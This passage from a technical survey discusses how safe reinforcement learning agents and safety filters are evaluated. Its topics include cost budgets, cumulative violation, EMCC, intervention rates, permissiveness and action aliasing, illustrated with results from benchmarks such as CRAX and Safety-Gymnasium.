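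Average cost and normalised cost describe the finished agent. For training, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, describe the *cost rate*. They credit it to Safety Gym, the suite that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019 and that Safety-Gymnasium later extended:

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{total cost during training}}{\text{number of training steps}}$$

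If every violation costs 1, the cost rate is simply the share of training steps with a violation.

CRAX adds a score for how far an agent exceeds its budget while it learns. Its *cumulative violation* is

$$\text{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

where Ĉ(t) is the episodic cost after t training steps, and the measurement runs from step T₀ to step T₁. A score of 0.5 means that the overshoot, averaged over training, was half the budget.

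This score shows budget violations during training that final results miss. In one CRAX task, a simulated human body has to run forward without exceeding a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared four algorithms on it, and all four finished within the budget. But three had exceeded it during training, and one of these, P3O, had an average overshoot larger than the budget itself. P3O also learned fastest overall, so a reader who saw only rewards and final costs would have had little reason to doubt it.

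Cumulative violation doesn't count costs below the budget. CRAX trains each agent for 500 million steps, or 500,000 episodes if each lasts 1,000 steps. An agent with 25 violations per episode, at a cost of 1 each, would commit 12.5 million violations during training and still have a cumulative violation of zero.

### Three agents that all pass

Suppose three agents have a budget of 25. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps and every violation costs 1.

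- Agent A has 25 isolated one-step violations in every episode, like a vehicle that keeps brushing the wall.
- Agent B has no violations in 19 episodes out of 20, and 500 consecutive ones in the twentieth. It normally drives perfectly but now and then pins itself against the wall for half the episode.
- Agent C has a safety filter and no violations.

| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average episodic cost | 25 | 25 | 0 |
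| Normalised cost | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Violations per step | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Share of episodes with a violation | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 25 | 500 | 0 |
| Average longest run of consecutive violations | 1 | 25 | 0 |

All three agents pass, though CRAX requires a cost strictly below 25, so A and B would each need one fewer violation to pass there. A results table that marks each agent only as safe or unsafe would not distinguish C from the other two, and the average cost does not distinguish A from B.

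The measures in the lower half of the table distinguish A from B, but they disagree about which is worse. A is twenty times worse by the share of episodes with a violation, while B is at least twenty times worse by the worst episodes or the longest run. Which measure matters depends on the harm. If the first touch is fatal, A kills someone on every trip and B on one trip in twenty. If a brief touch only scratches the paint but long contact starts a fire, B is more dangerous.

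Agent B's score also depends on luck. Eckel and colleagues evaluated each trained agent on ten episodes in their Safety-Gymnasium tasks. If B's bad episodes come at random, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten would be bad, and B would then have a measured cost of zero, just like C.

Luck also affects cumulative violation, but in the opposite direction. Suppose B behaves this way throughout training. Its true average never exceeds the budget, so its cumulative violation should be zero. But if each estimate of Ĉ(t) comes from a single episode, one estimate in twenty overshoots by 475, and the score is about 0.95. With 128 episodes per estimate, the score falls to roughly 0.15. Agent A scores zero in both cases. Because B's score depends on the number of episodes, two laboratories can compare cumulative violation only if they averaged over similar numbers of episodes.

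### Counting consecutive violations

Eckel and colleagues wanted a score that distinguishes between agents with similar total costs but different lengths of unbroken violation. They give the example of two paths through a small simulated world, in which an agent should get as close as possible to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden grey zone. Both paths have a similar total cost, but the longest unbroken run of violations is eight steps on one and three on the other. They consider the path with the shorter runs better exploration, because the agent stays near the edge of the forbidden zone and so learns where that edge is.

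Their score is the *expected maximum consecutive cost steps*, or EMCC. It starts from a *rollout*, the batch of episodes that an algorithm collects between two updates of its policy. For each episode τ in a rollout D, let m be the longest run of violations and l the episode's length. Then

$$\text{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{m_\tau}{l_\tau},\qquad \text{EMCC}=\text{average of }\text{MCC}_D\text{ over training}$$

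They usually calculate it separately for each third of training, since agents explore most at the beginning. In their Safety-Gymnasium results they also average only the highest tenth of the MCC values.

The bottom row of the table above shows a simplified EMCC that doesn't divide by episode length. With the division, and with one episode per rollout, agents A, B and C have EMCCs of 0.001, 0.025 and 0.

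EMCC can change with the number of episodes in a rollout, because the formula takes the worst one. With ten episodes per rollout, 40 per cent of rollouts contain at least one of B's bad episodes, and its EMCC rises from 0.025 to 0.20 although its behaviour is the same. Agent A stays at 0.001. This matters for the paper's own comparisons because its algorithms collected different numbers of episodes per rollout. The *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from episodes the current policy has just produced, collected ten, or twenty on one task. The *off-policy* algorithms, which can reuse old experience, collected one.

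In the one task with twenty episodes per rollout, a robot moves around a circle inside a boundary. SAC-Lag, an off-policy algorithm, had nearly twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag, an on-policy one (0.33 against 0.17), and more than twice the final cost (182 against 75). Yet SAC-Lag's EMCC in the last third of training was far lower, at 0.21 against 0.58. Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that cost rate is too simple a measure of safety. They may be right, but TRPO-Lag's EMCC uses the worst of twenty episodes each time, while SAC-Lag's uses a single episode, so some of the gap could come from the number of episodes.

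Comparing two off-policy algorithms on the same task avoids that problem. WCSAC, which is designed to limit the cost of bad episodes, had a cost rate of 0.18, against 0.33 for SAC-Lag. But in the last third of training, its longest runs of violations in the worst tenth of rollouts took up 64 per cent of an episode, against 21 per cent for SAC-Lag. Here EMCC does show a difference that cost rate misses. All these figures are averages over only three training runs. In CRAX's later and much larger test, the 95 per cent confidence interval at three runs extended on average about 40 per cent either side of the mean.

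### What a cost of 25 stands for

So far, each violation has had a cost of 1. In practice, the environment's designer sets the cost, so a budget of 25 can allow very different numbers of violations in different environments.

In one CRAX task, a robot earns reward by circling a point, but the best circle lies outside the permitted area. At the hardest level, an agent trained without any constraint spends a whole example episode outside. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and this agent's average cost is 99.4, so each step outside apparently adds about 0.1. A budget of 25 would therefore allow about 250 steps outside, a quarter of the episode. In other tasks, the cost depends on how severe the violation is. For example, a robot's foot adds more cost when it lands in the middle of a hazard than when it grazes the edge. Episode lengths vary from 200 to 2,000 steps, but the budget stays at 25.

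#### Episodes that continue after a crash

In many benchmark tasks, a violation does not end the episode. The agent drives through a hazard, collects its cost and keeps earning reward. This is reasonable for a zone of rough ground, but with a collision, the total cost depends on what happens afterwards. A vehicle that hits a wall and bounces off has a cost of 1, while one that hits it just as hard and gets stuck may have a cost of 500. Because the score measures time spent in violation, readers cannot work out the number of accidents from it.

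Because hitting a hazard doesn't end the episode, an agent can also increase its reward by driving through hazards. In CRAX's easiest driving task, the unconstrained agent earned a reward of 36.6 with a cost of 100.4, partly by cutting straight through hazards on its way between goals. The same driving would have earned much less if the episode had ended at the first hazard.

#### Episodes that stop early

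Stopping episodes early distorts the reported cost in a different way. Some of OmniSafe's algorithms turn the task into an *early-terminated* Markov decision process, which ends an episode once the accumulated cost reaches a set value. A footnote to the results explains that some of these algorithms therefore have an average cost of exactly 25.00. That figure reflects the stopping rule and doesn't show how many violations would have followed if the episode had continued.

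If the test ends every episode when its cost reaches 25, Agent B's bad episodes cost 25 instead of 500, and its average cost drops from 25 to 1.25. Agent A's average stays at 25, so B looks twenty times safer than A even though neither agent has changed.

Episodes can also end early because the robot falls over, which can lower the cost per episode. Eckel and colleagues observed this with a one-legged hopping robot that had to obey a speed limit. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than a competing algorithm, but its episodes were also much shorter. An agent that falls after 50 steps with 10 violations has a lower total than one that hops for 1,000 steps with 30 violations, even though it breaks the limit in 20 per cent of its steps rather than 3 per cent. Dividing the cost by episode length, as EMCC does, corrects for this. Reporting the average episode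 length beside the cost would also alert readers to the problem.

#### Agents that spend the whole budget

An agent with a cost budget has no reason to keep its cost below the budget if it can earn more reward at the budget. In CRAX's easiest driving task, five of the eight algorithms finished with costs within 0.2 of the budget of 25, so their costs mostly reflect the budget that was set.

A tiny difference in cost can then decide whether an agent is classed as safe or unsafe. On that task, the FOCOPS algorithm earned a reward of 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, and PPOLag earned 34.3 at 24.9. CRAX counts PPOLag as the winner and FOCOPS as unsafe, along with the unconstrained agent, whose cost was 100.4.

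An agent can also pass without having learned anything about safety. On the easiest level of a walking task with hazards on the path, the unconstrained agent's cost was 15, so the budget had no effect. At the hardest level of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, PPOLag passed with a cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.0.

An agent trained with a cost budget can still have zero cost. In a swimming task with a speed limit, one OmniSafe agent had an average cost of 0.00, with no variation, although its budget was 25. The same algorithm averaged between 13 and 17 on the five other speed-limit tasks. Its training objective does not favor a cost of 0 over a cost of 24, so the zero was a by-product of how this agent happened to swim.

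#### Dividing by a budget of zero

Normalised cost and cumulative violation both divide by the cost budget d, so they are undefined when d is zero, which is the budget a designer would choose for collisions. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes the scores finite, but they then depend on an arbitrary choice of constant. A single violation per episode would score 10 with a constant of 0.1 and 1,000 with a constant of 0.001. At a budget of zero, it is better to report the undivided cost or the share of episodes with any violation.

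Tomilin and colleagues suggest that researchers can use CRAX to test methods with strict guarantees under the tightest budgets. Anyone who tests with a budget of zero will have to omit or replace the cumulative violation metric.

### Agents trained for zero

The agents above had permission to violate. Training an agent with a budget of zero is harder than changing one setting.

Many algorithms, including PPOLag, subtract the cost from the reward after multiplying it by a penalty λ. After each batch of episodes they adjust λ according to the difference between the measured cost and the budget:

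$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\hat J_C-d)\big)$$

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. With d = 25, the penalty λ rises when cost is above 25 and falls when it is below, so it can settle at a value that holds the cost near 25. With d = 0, cost minus d can never be negative, so every violation during training raises λ and nothing lowers it. This probably explains part of the trouble Wagner and colleagues found with zero budgets. They note that agents tend to be unsafe when the penalty is small and overcautious when it is large, and that the outcome depends heavily on how the designer tunes the algorithm.

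*Safe set actor-critic*, a 2021 algorithm, is designed to reach zero violations only once training has converged, so violations during training don't count against it.

Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm, SB-TRPO, modifies an older algorithm, constrained policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy may change in one update. If no policy within that limit has zero cost, the older algorithm reduces cost as fast as possible, regardless of reward.

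They use a small example to show how this goes wrong. To earn its reward, an agent has to enter a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. But at first the agent sometimes takes the dangerous action, so entering is risky, and the older algorithm never makes entering more likely. The agent becomes safe by staying out, but if it starts with a 10 per cent chance of entering, it can never earn more than a tenth of the best possible reward.

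SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction possible in one update. If the current cost is 10, the lowest cost that one update can reach is 8, and β is 0.7, the update must reduce the cost by at least 1.4. It can use the remaining freedom to increase reward. In the example, the agent can therefore learn the safe action instead of avoiding the second state.

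For β below 1, Wagner and colleagues prove that the idealised update also approaches the highest reward available at zero cost. The proof concerns the limit of infinitely many updates, so the cost may still be above zero when training stops. They claim "high safety" rather than zero violations for the practical version on Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the budget altogether. They give the agent an imaginary chance of survival, which starts at 1. In their experiments, each violation of cost c multiplies it by

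$$e^{-kc}$$

for some constant k, and rewards count for less as survival falls. An early violation therefore devalues everything that comes after it. The constraint requires the average chance of survival to be at least ρ, a number strictly between 0 and 1.

This reverses the ranking that EMCC gives agents A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose k = 0.1 and survival is measured at the end of an episode (the paper uses a random moment). Agent A has 25 violations in every episode, so its survival is about 0.08. Agent B has no violations in 19 of 20 episodes, so its average survival is 0.95. If B's bad episode had 900 violations instead of 500, its average cost would rise from 25 to 45, but its average survival would still be 0.95, because the first few dozen violations already bring survival in that episode close to zero. Milosevic and colleagues prove that, in general, expected cost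 can grow without limit while the survival score stays the same.

They don't claim zero violations, and say that their method offers "no hard action-level guarantee". In their main experiment, they train a simulated human body with 90 muscles to walk. The violations are things like excessive joint torque or force on the ground, which indicate that the gait is getting worse. The agent's walking looked as realistic as that of a specialised earlier method, and it reached its best result after 21 million training steps rather than 90 million. On Safety-Gymnasium, they found that survival works well on some tasks, while others need a constraint on total cost.

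### When a budget is the right target

The main advantage of a budget over a filter is that the agent needs no model of the system. It needs only a simulator, or some other place to practise, and a signal for each violation. It may be impossible to write a model that covers everything a walking robot can do, because its feet slip and bounce. Wagner and colleagues add that running a shield can take a lot of computation.

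Some costs, such as battery charge and wear, do add up. Milosevic and colleagues propose an alternative to a cumulative budget, but they consider such a budget natural for total exposure. For example, a dose of radiation counts the same toward a worker's annual limit whichever month the worker receives it. For such quantities, the difference between A and B matters much less.

Tomilin and colleagues argue that perfect safety is sometimes unattainable for a self-driving car, because its sensors are imperfect and pedestrians are unpredictable, so the aim has to be to reduce unsafe behaviour as far as possible. They contrast this with control of a nuclear reactor, where there is no margin for error. A supporter of hard constraints could answer that the car's designer should guarantee something narrower, such as never *causing* a collision, instead of budgeting for collisions. But that guarantee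 would not cover every collision, and a designer who also wants to reduce the rest needs some way to count them.

Agents with a cost budget can also be good at staying within it. PPOLag finished within its budget of 25 in 23 of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and exceeded it by 0.3 in the other. This is a useful result if a cost of 25 is acceptable, even though PPOLag often earned less reward than the algorithms it was compared with.

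The budget can then be used to adjust how strictly the agent limits violations. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced reward by far more than raising it to 35 increased it. If that pattern continues below 15, removing each of the last few violations will sacrifice more reward than removing earlier ones.

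## What to measure when every method reports zero violations

If a safety filter has a valid proof and a correct model, every agent that uses it will have zero violations, whatever the agent has learned. Scores based on violations can't rank these agents, so researchers also measure how well the agents do their task, how often the filter intervenes, and how much harmless behaviour it forbids. All of these measures can mislead, and an agent that does nothing can score perfectly on several of them.

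### A vehicle that never moves

In the vehicle-and-wall example, suppose the filter approves only full braking and replaces every other action with it. This filter meets the conditions of the induction proof, so its guarantee is as strong as that of any other hard filter. The vehicle stops, perhaps 50 metres short of the parking line, and has zero violations throughout the test.

The safety proof still holds for a vehicle that stays parked, because the constraints only forbid certain behavior and a parked vehicle violates none of them. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly cautious filter leaves an agent with only trivial safe actions, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

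Suppose the designer trains an agent behind this filter and subtracts reward for each intervention. The agent learns to propose full braking itself. From then on, the filter changes nothing, the vehicle never gets near the wall, and the check takes almost no computing time. Of the usual measures, only task performance and permissiveness would reveal the problem.

### Return and task completion

The *return* is the total reward of an episode, and the completion rate is the share of N test episodes in which the agent finished its task:

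$$R=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad \text{completion rate}=\frac{\text{episodes with the task finished}}{N}$$

A method can earn a high return with a low completion rate. If a vehicle starts 50 metres from the parking line, earns one point per metre of progress and always stops 5 metres short, it gets 90 per cent of the possible return but has a completion rate of zero. Completion rate also doesn't measure speed, so a vehicle that parks in ten seconds scores the same as one that takes ten minutes.

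Authors who train agents with a penalty for interventions should leave that penalty out of the return they report, as Krasowski and colleagues do in their training curves. Otherwise an agent's return can rise just because the filter intervenes less. An unfiltered agent's return is a poor estimate of the best possible result, because part of it may come from breaking the constraint.

### Interventions and corrections

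The intervention rate is the share of steps at which the filter changed the proposed action a into a different action ã. The average correction measures how large the changes were:

$$\text{IR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\tilde a_t\neq a_t],\qquad \text{average correction}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\tilde a_t-a_t\|$$

Suppose one filter lowers a vehicle's acceleration by 0.01 m/s² at 500 of 1,000 steps, while another changes an acceleration of 2 m/s² to full braking at 4 m/s² at 5 of 1,000 steps. A passenger would notice only the second filter, but the first seems a hundred times more intrusive when measured by intervention rate (50 per cent against 0.5 per cent). The average corrections are 0.005 and 0.03 m/s² over all steps, or 0.01 and 6 m/s² over only the steps with an intervention.

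The intervention rate may be low because the agent is skilful, because it is stationary, or because the filter is failing to recognise dangerous actions. A low rate also does not prove that the agent would be safe without its filter. Testers can find that out only by removing the filter.

The intervention rate also depends on what counts as a step. An agent might choose an action once a second while the filter checks it ten times a second. In ten seconds of driving, a single correction lasting a tenth of a second then gives a rate of 10 per cent if the rate is calculated over the agent's ten steps, or 1 per cent if it is calculated over the filter's hundred checks. With continuous actions, authors need to state a tolerance, because a numerical solver may return a safe action with a tiny rounding error, which a strict comparison would count as an intervention.

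The size of a correction depends on units. For a car with a throttle and a steering wheel, the formula adds metres per second squared to radians, so the result changes if the designer rescales either one.

### Permissiveness

Permissiveness needs a reference, the set of behaviour that is truly safe. Let S* be the largest invariant safe set and S_φ the set of states in which the filter approves at least one action. For a state s, let A*(s) be the actions that keep the system in S*, and A_φ(s) the actions that the filter approves. Then

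$$P_{\text{states}}=\frac{\text{vol}(S_\varphi\cap S^*)}{\text{vol}(S^*)},\qquad P_{\text{actions}}(s)=\frac{\text{vol}(A_\varphi(s)\cap A^*(s))}{\text{vol}(A^*(s))}$$

where vol is the length, area or volume of a set. The intersections make sure that a faulty filter gets no credit for approving unsafe behaviour.

The filter that allows only full braking shows why both versions of permissiveness are needed. It allows an action in every state from which the vehicle can still stop, so its permissiveness over states is 100 per cent. But that action is a single point in a continuous range, so its permissiveness over actions is zero almost everywhere.

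The percentage of truly safe states that a filter allows also depends on the region chosen for the calculation. For example, a filter that requires twice the stopping distance allows 71 per cent of them when the region covers distances up to 50 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s. Extending the region to 200 metres raises the figure to 91 per cent, because most of the added states are far from the wall and any sensible filter would allow them.

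S* is usually unknown for a system with many state variables. Researchers can still compare the sizes of two filters' safe sets, but they can't tell how much safe behaviour both filters forbid.

### Margins, solver failures and computing time

For a control barrier function, a tester can report the lowest value of h over all steps t of all test episodes i:

$$h_{\min}=\min_{i,\,t}\ h(s_t^i)$$

A negative value means that the system left the safe set, even if it never touched the wall. The reported value has to be the minimum over all episodes, because averaging can hide a failure. If 99 episodes have a minimum of 1 and one has a minimum of −5, the average of the minimums is still 0.94.

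A larger minimum h isn't necessarily better. The fastest safe approach to the wall ends at h = 0 by design, while a parked vehicle keeps a large margin. Values from different filters aren't comparable, because multiplying h by ten leaves the safe set unchanged. The accuracy of h also depends on the braking deceleration it assumes. At 15 metres from the wall and 10 m/s, h is 2.5 if the brakes deliver 4 m/s², but if they deliver only 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 16.7 metres to stop and will hit the wall.

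For filters that solve an optimisation problem, testers can count the steps at which the solver needed slack on the safety constraint or found no solution:

$$\text{slack rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\sigma_t>\varepsilon],\qquad \text{infeasibility rate}=\frac{\text{steps without a solution}}{T}$$

The small tolerance ε excludes rounding errors. The largest σ is still needed alongside the slack rate, because one large slack can matter more than hundreds of tiny ones. An infeasibility rate of zero means little if the program has slack on its safety constraint, since such a program always has a solution. A high infeasibility rate need not mean danger if a verified fallback takes over each time, but the paper should then say how much of the safety came from the fallback.

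Finally, a filter has to finish its calculation before the next decision is due. If τ is its computing time at a step and Δt the time between decisions, the useful number is the share of missed deadlines:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[\tau_t>\Delta t]$$

Papers often report a filter's average computing time rather than its longest. A filter that usually takes 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 300 has a low average, but a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 3 metres during one of the slow calculations. Computing times also depend on the processor, so times measured on a desktop may not hold on a robot's small computer.

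### Three filters with the same safe set

Krasowski and colleagues used several of these measures in a benchmark that they published in 2023. They wanted to know how the way in which a filter changes actions affects learning, so they gave every filter the same invariant safe set. They tested three ways:

- *Replacement* swaps an unsafe action for another one. In the main comparison this was a safe action drawn at random. In further tests it came from a fail-safe controller.
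- *Projection* picks the nearest safe action, as a safety layer does.
- *Masking* offers the agent only safe actions, as a preemptive shield does.

The tasks were to balance an inverted pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor at a point. The quadrotor moved only in a vertical plane, and random disturbances of limited size pushed it. The researchers trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor. DQN and one version of PPO chose from a short list of actions, while TD3, SAC and another version of PPO chose from a continuous range.

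They also varied what the algorithm learned from after the filter intervened. It could receive the action the agent proposed, the action the filter executed, the proposed action with a penalty subtracted from the reward, or both of the last two as separate examples.

All the filtered agents were safe during and after training. Averaged over the five algorithms, replacement earned more reward on the quadrotor than projection or masking and intervened much less than projection. With both replacement and projection, a constant penalty was enough to give the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, and these agents did better than the average unfiltered agent.

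With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution, which meant reusing an earlier solution or calling the fail-safe controller. Projection also moves unsafe actions to the edge of what is safe, which often left few safe actions at the next step, and hardly any after several unsafe proposals in a row. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. Their tables of trained agents list reward, intervention rate and violations, but not how often the solver failed.

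#### Zero violations with interventions on 76 per cent of steps

After training, the researchers tested each variant for 30 episodes. The table shows some of their results. None of the agents shown had a violation. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Task and algorithm | Filter | Learned from | Reward | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, PPO (continuous) | Projection | Executed action | −1.14 | 76% |
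| Pendulum, PPO (continuous) | Projection | Proposed action with penalty | −0.07 | 0% |
| Quadrotor, PPO (discrete) | Projection | Executed action | −0.44 | 74% |
| Quadrotor, PPO (discrete) | Projection | Proposed action with penalty | −0.24 | 2% |
| Quadrotor, SAC | Projection | Proposed action with penalty | −0.19 | 49% |
| Quadrotor, SAC | Random replacement | Proposed action with penalty | −0.15 | 5% |
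| Quadrotor, TD3 | Projection | Executed action | −0.21 | 28% |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | Fail-safe replacement | Proposed action | −0.26 | 5% |

In the first row, the filter overrode the agent at about three out of four steps, and the agent performed the pendulum task far worse than the other continuous PPO variants, which scored between −0.06 and −0.13. A reader who saw only the violation column would have no reason to prefer one variant over another.

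This failure probably comes from the training data. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so if the record contains the filter's action instead of the agent's own, PPO updates the policy using an action the agent didn't choose. Krasowski and colleagues found that this consistently harmed PPO, and they recommend learning from executed actions only when the algorithm is off-policy.

They also report that a lower intervention rate often goes with a higher reward. In the last two rows, however, projection intervened more than five times as often as fail-safe replacement, yet its agent got a higher reward, so the intervention rate isn't a substitute for measuring performance.

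An agent can reach zero violations without a filter. On the quadrotor, the unfiltered PPO agent with discrete actions finished training with a violation score of 0.00 and a reward of −0.11, as good as the best filtered agent with the same algorithm. The unfiltered TD3, SAC and continuous PPO agents had violation scores between 0.94 and 0.96.

#### A different measure for masking

The intervention rates for masking aren't comparable with the others. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range of actions to fit inside the safe range, so the mask slightly changes nearly every action. A count of changed actions would come out close to 100 per cent even where the mask hardly mattered. They therefore compare the volume V of the set of safe actions, averaged over an episode, with its volume when the system is at its target:

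$$\frac{V_{\text{episode}}}{V_{\text{equilibrium}}}$$

Taken literally, a low ratio means that the mask left the agent very few actions. But the tables give 0.00 for masked agents that balanced the pendulum well, so the reported value is presumably one minus the ratio. In either form, the number measures how many actions were available, while the replacement and projection rates measure how often the filter changed the agent's action. A value of 30 per cent for a mask therefore can't be compared with 30 per cent for a projection.

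The ratio's denominator is the filter's own set at the target, not the set of truly safe actions, so the ratio doesn't strictly measure permissiveness either. This matters here because the masking method required the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range. A vehicle that can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 4 m/s² has an acceleration range centred on −1 m/s². If only actions from −4 to −2 m/s² are safe, no box centred on −1 fits inside that range, and the method can't be used. Although the three filters shared a safe set of states, masking could not always offer the agent all the actions that this set allowed.

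Both tasks in this benchmark are also easy for filters because the target lies well inside the safe set. An agent that does the task well therefore stays away from the boundary, which wouldn't be true of a vehicle that has to park close to a wall.

### Reducing emergency stops

Safety interventions can also do harm. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sudden braking is uncomfortable for people and hard on the machine, and that a robot loses time when it restarts from a full stop. They aimed to reduce the number of these stops without weakening the safety guarantee.

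Their shield is a rollout filter whose fallback is to bring the robot to a full stop. It checks that the space the robot might occupy never overlaps the space any obstacle might occupy. Each of the agent's actions lasts several shield steps, so the robot can begin an action safely and still make an emergency stop partway through.

To prevent this, Thumm and colleagues check the whole action before it begins. *Proactive replacement* draws random actions until one passes, and uses a neutral action if none passes within a fixed number of attempts. *Proactive projection* searches the straight line towards the robot's intended position for the farthest point it can safely reach. If either method fails, the shield can still stop the robot.

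Replacement and projection were both tested in a simulation in which a six-jointed robot arm had to reach a target close to a moving person. With the shield alone, emergency interventions occurred at 2.5 per cent of steps, and at up to 7.5 per cent early in training. Adding either method cut the rate to about 0.25 per cent, which is one intervention instead of ten in a full episode of 400 steps. Replacement did not reduce performance, while projection reduced it slightly. Neither added much computing time per step, except at some slow steps where replacement used up its attempts without success.

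Replacement was much less effective on driving tasks in Safety Gym because the random draws often found no action that passed. Projection still removed most of the interventions on those tasks, but the reward was slightly lower.

These figures count only fail-safe interventions, not the steps at which proactive projection changes the agent's action. If the intervention rate included every step at which any component altered the action, the reduction would be smaller, and the agent itself might not have become any safer. Fewer sudden stops are still a real improvement for a person standing next to the arm, but readers need to know which components' changes the reported rate includes.

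Thumm and colleagues also tried to train the agent to avoid interventions. They first used a fixed penalty, which was hard to set. In a Safety Gym task with buttons to press, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect, while at 0.1 the agent put avoiding the shield ahead of the task and its performance collapsed. They then trained the agent with a limit on interventions, while the shield continued to enforce safety. In Safety Gym this agent earned less reward than the one with proactive projection. With the robot arm, it never learned a policy that combined good performance with few interventions, even after extensive tuning.

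The button tasks also show why it matters which rules a zero-violation claim covers. The shielded agents had costs above zero in these tasks because the shield didn't include the rule against pressing wrong buttons. The shield's proof assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which may not be true on a button because the button can change from right to wrong as the robot touches it. The agents did avoid all other collisions.

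### Action aliasing

Krasowski and colleagues found that a constant penalty helped, while Thumm and colleagues found it either useless or destructive. The reason to expect a penalty to help depends on what an agent can learn from a corrected action.

Suppose the vehicle is 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and its barrier function requires braking at 3 m/s² or harder. The agent might propose to accelerate at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or brake at 2 m/s². The filter changes all three proposals to braking at 3 m/s². The vehicle then moves the same way and receives the same reward in each case, so the agent's experience doesn't show which proposal was closest to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*.

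Aliasing is a problem because many algorithms improve a policy by following a slope. A *critic*, a network trained to predict future reward, estimates how the reward would change if the action changed a little, and the algorithm adjusts the policy in the direction of improvement. If Φ(x, u) is the filter's output for state x and proposed action u, and two unsafe proposals u₁ and u₂ have the same output, then an accurate critic q must give them the same value:

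$$\Phi(x,u_1)=\Phi(x,u_2)\ \Rightarrow\ q(x,u_1)=q(x,u_2)$$

The critic is therefore flat between +2 and −3 m/s², so the agent has no slope to follow. With two or more action variables, the agent loses only the information about moving straight towards or away from the boundary of the safe actions, and can still learn to move along it. At a corner where several constraints meet, it loses information about more directions.

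Aliasing also makes the size of corrections harder to interpret. Without a penalty, an agent gets no learning signal to propose −2 rather than +2, so a large average correction may reflect that missing signal as much as a dangerous policy.

A penalty that grows with the correction restores the slope. Markgraf and colleagues subtract

$$w\,\|u-\Phi(x,u)\|^2$$

from the reward, where w sets the strength of the penalty. With w = 0.1, the three proposals lose 2.5, 0.9 and 0.1 points, so the agent can tell that it's getting warmer. A constant penalty takes the same amount from all three and shows only that they lie on the wrong side of the boundary. That can be enough if the agent tries many different actions and happens to find a safe one. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies, including experiments with a real quadrotor, in which proportional penalties often worked better than constant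 ones or none.

### The filter as part of the environment or of the policy

A designer can present the filter to the learning algorithm in two ways. In the first, the filter counts as part of the environment. The agent proposes an action, something happens, and the critic has to work out the filter's effect from the data. In the second, the filter is the last stage of the policy, and the critic judges only executed actions. The algorithm then differentiates through the filter using the chain rule, where θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters:

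$$\nabla_\theta\,\Phi(x,\pi_\theta(x))=\nabla_u\Phi(x,u)\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(x)$$

The second way produces no update for a corrected action, even though it seems better informed because it accounts for exactly how the filter's output changes with the proposal. If the vehicle's agent changes its proposal from 0 to −1, the output stays at −3, so the first factor is zero and so is the whole update.

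Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same for both placements of the filter. For some algorithms, the placement makes no difference to training either. A2C, for example, samples its actions at random and learns only how good each state is. Its updates depend on the states, the rewards and the probability of the proposed action, which are identical for both placements.

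Whether the filter is part of the policy or the environment does matter for algorithms such as TD3, which use a deterministic policy and a critic that scores actions. With the filter in the policy, the loss of information is exact and permanent. With the filter in the environment, the loss depends on the critic, which in practice is never perfectly flat. Its errors can leave a slight slope that happens to lead the agent back towards safe actions.

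The experiments support this explanation. Markgraf and colleagues trained TD3 and A2C on four tasks (a pendulum, a quadrotor, navigation with obstacles, and heating a building at low electricity cost), with seven training runs for each variant. Without a remedy for aliasing, TD3 did clearly better with the filter in the environment than with the filter in the policy on every task except the pendulum, where the two were about equal. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

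They tried two remedies for the filter in the policy. The first adds the squared correction at the current step as a penalty to the quantity that the policy minimises. This pulls an unsafe proposal only as far as the boundary. The second, their own proposal, trains an additional critic to predict all future corrections. For the vehicle, braking harder now means fewer corrections later, so the critic can steer the policy towards actions well inside the safe range. The critic worked better for balancing and heating, where safe behaviour and good performance mostly coincide. The penalty worked better for navigation, where the shortest route passes close to the obstacles and the best safe actions lie on the boundary.

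On each task, at least one of the two remedies raised the performance of TD3 with the filter in the policy enough that it matched or outperformed TD3 with the filter in the environment and a proportional penalty. The comparison uses the best of four values of w for each remedy, so a designer who can't try several values may see smaller gains. On the pendulum, a large w made the version with the filter in the environment much worse.

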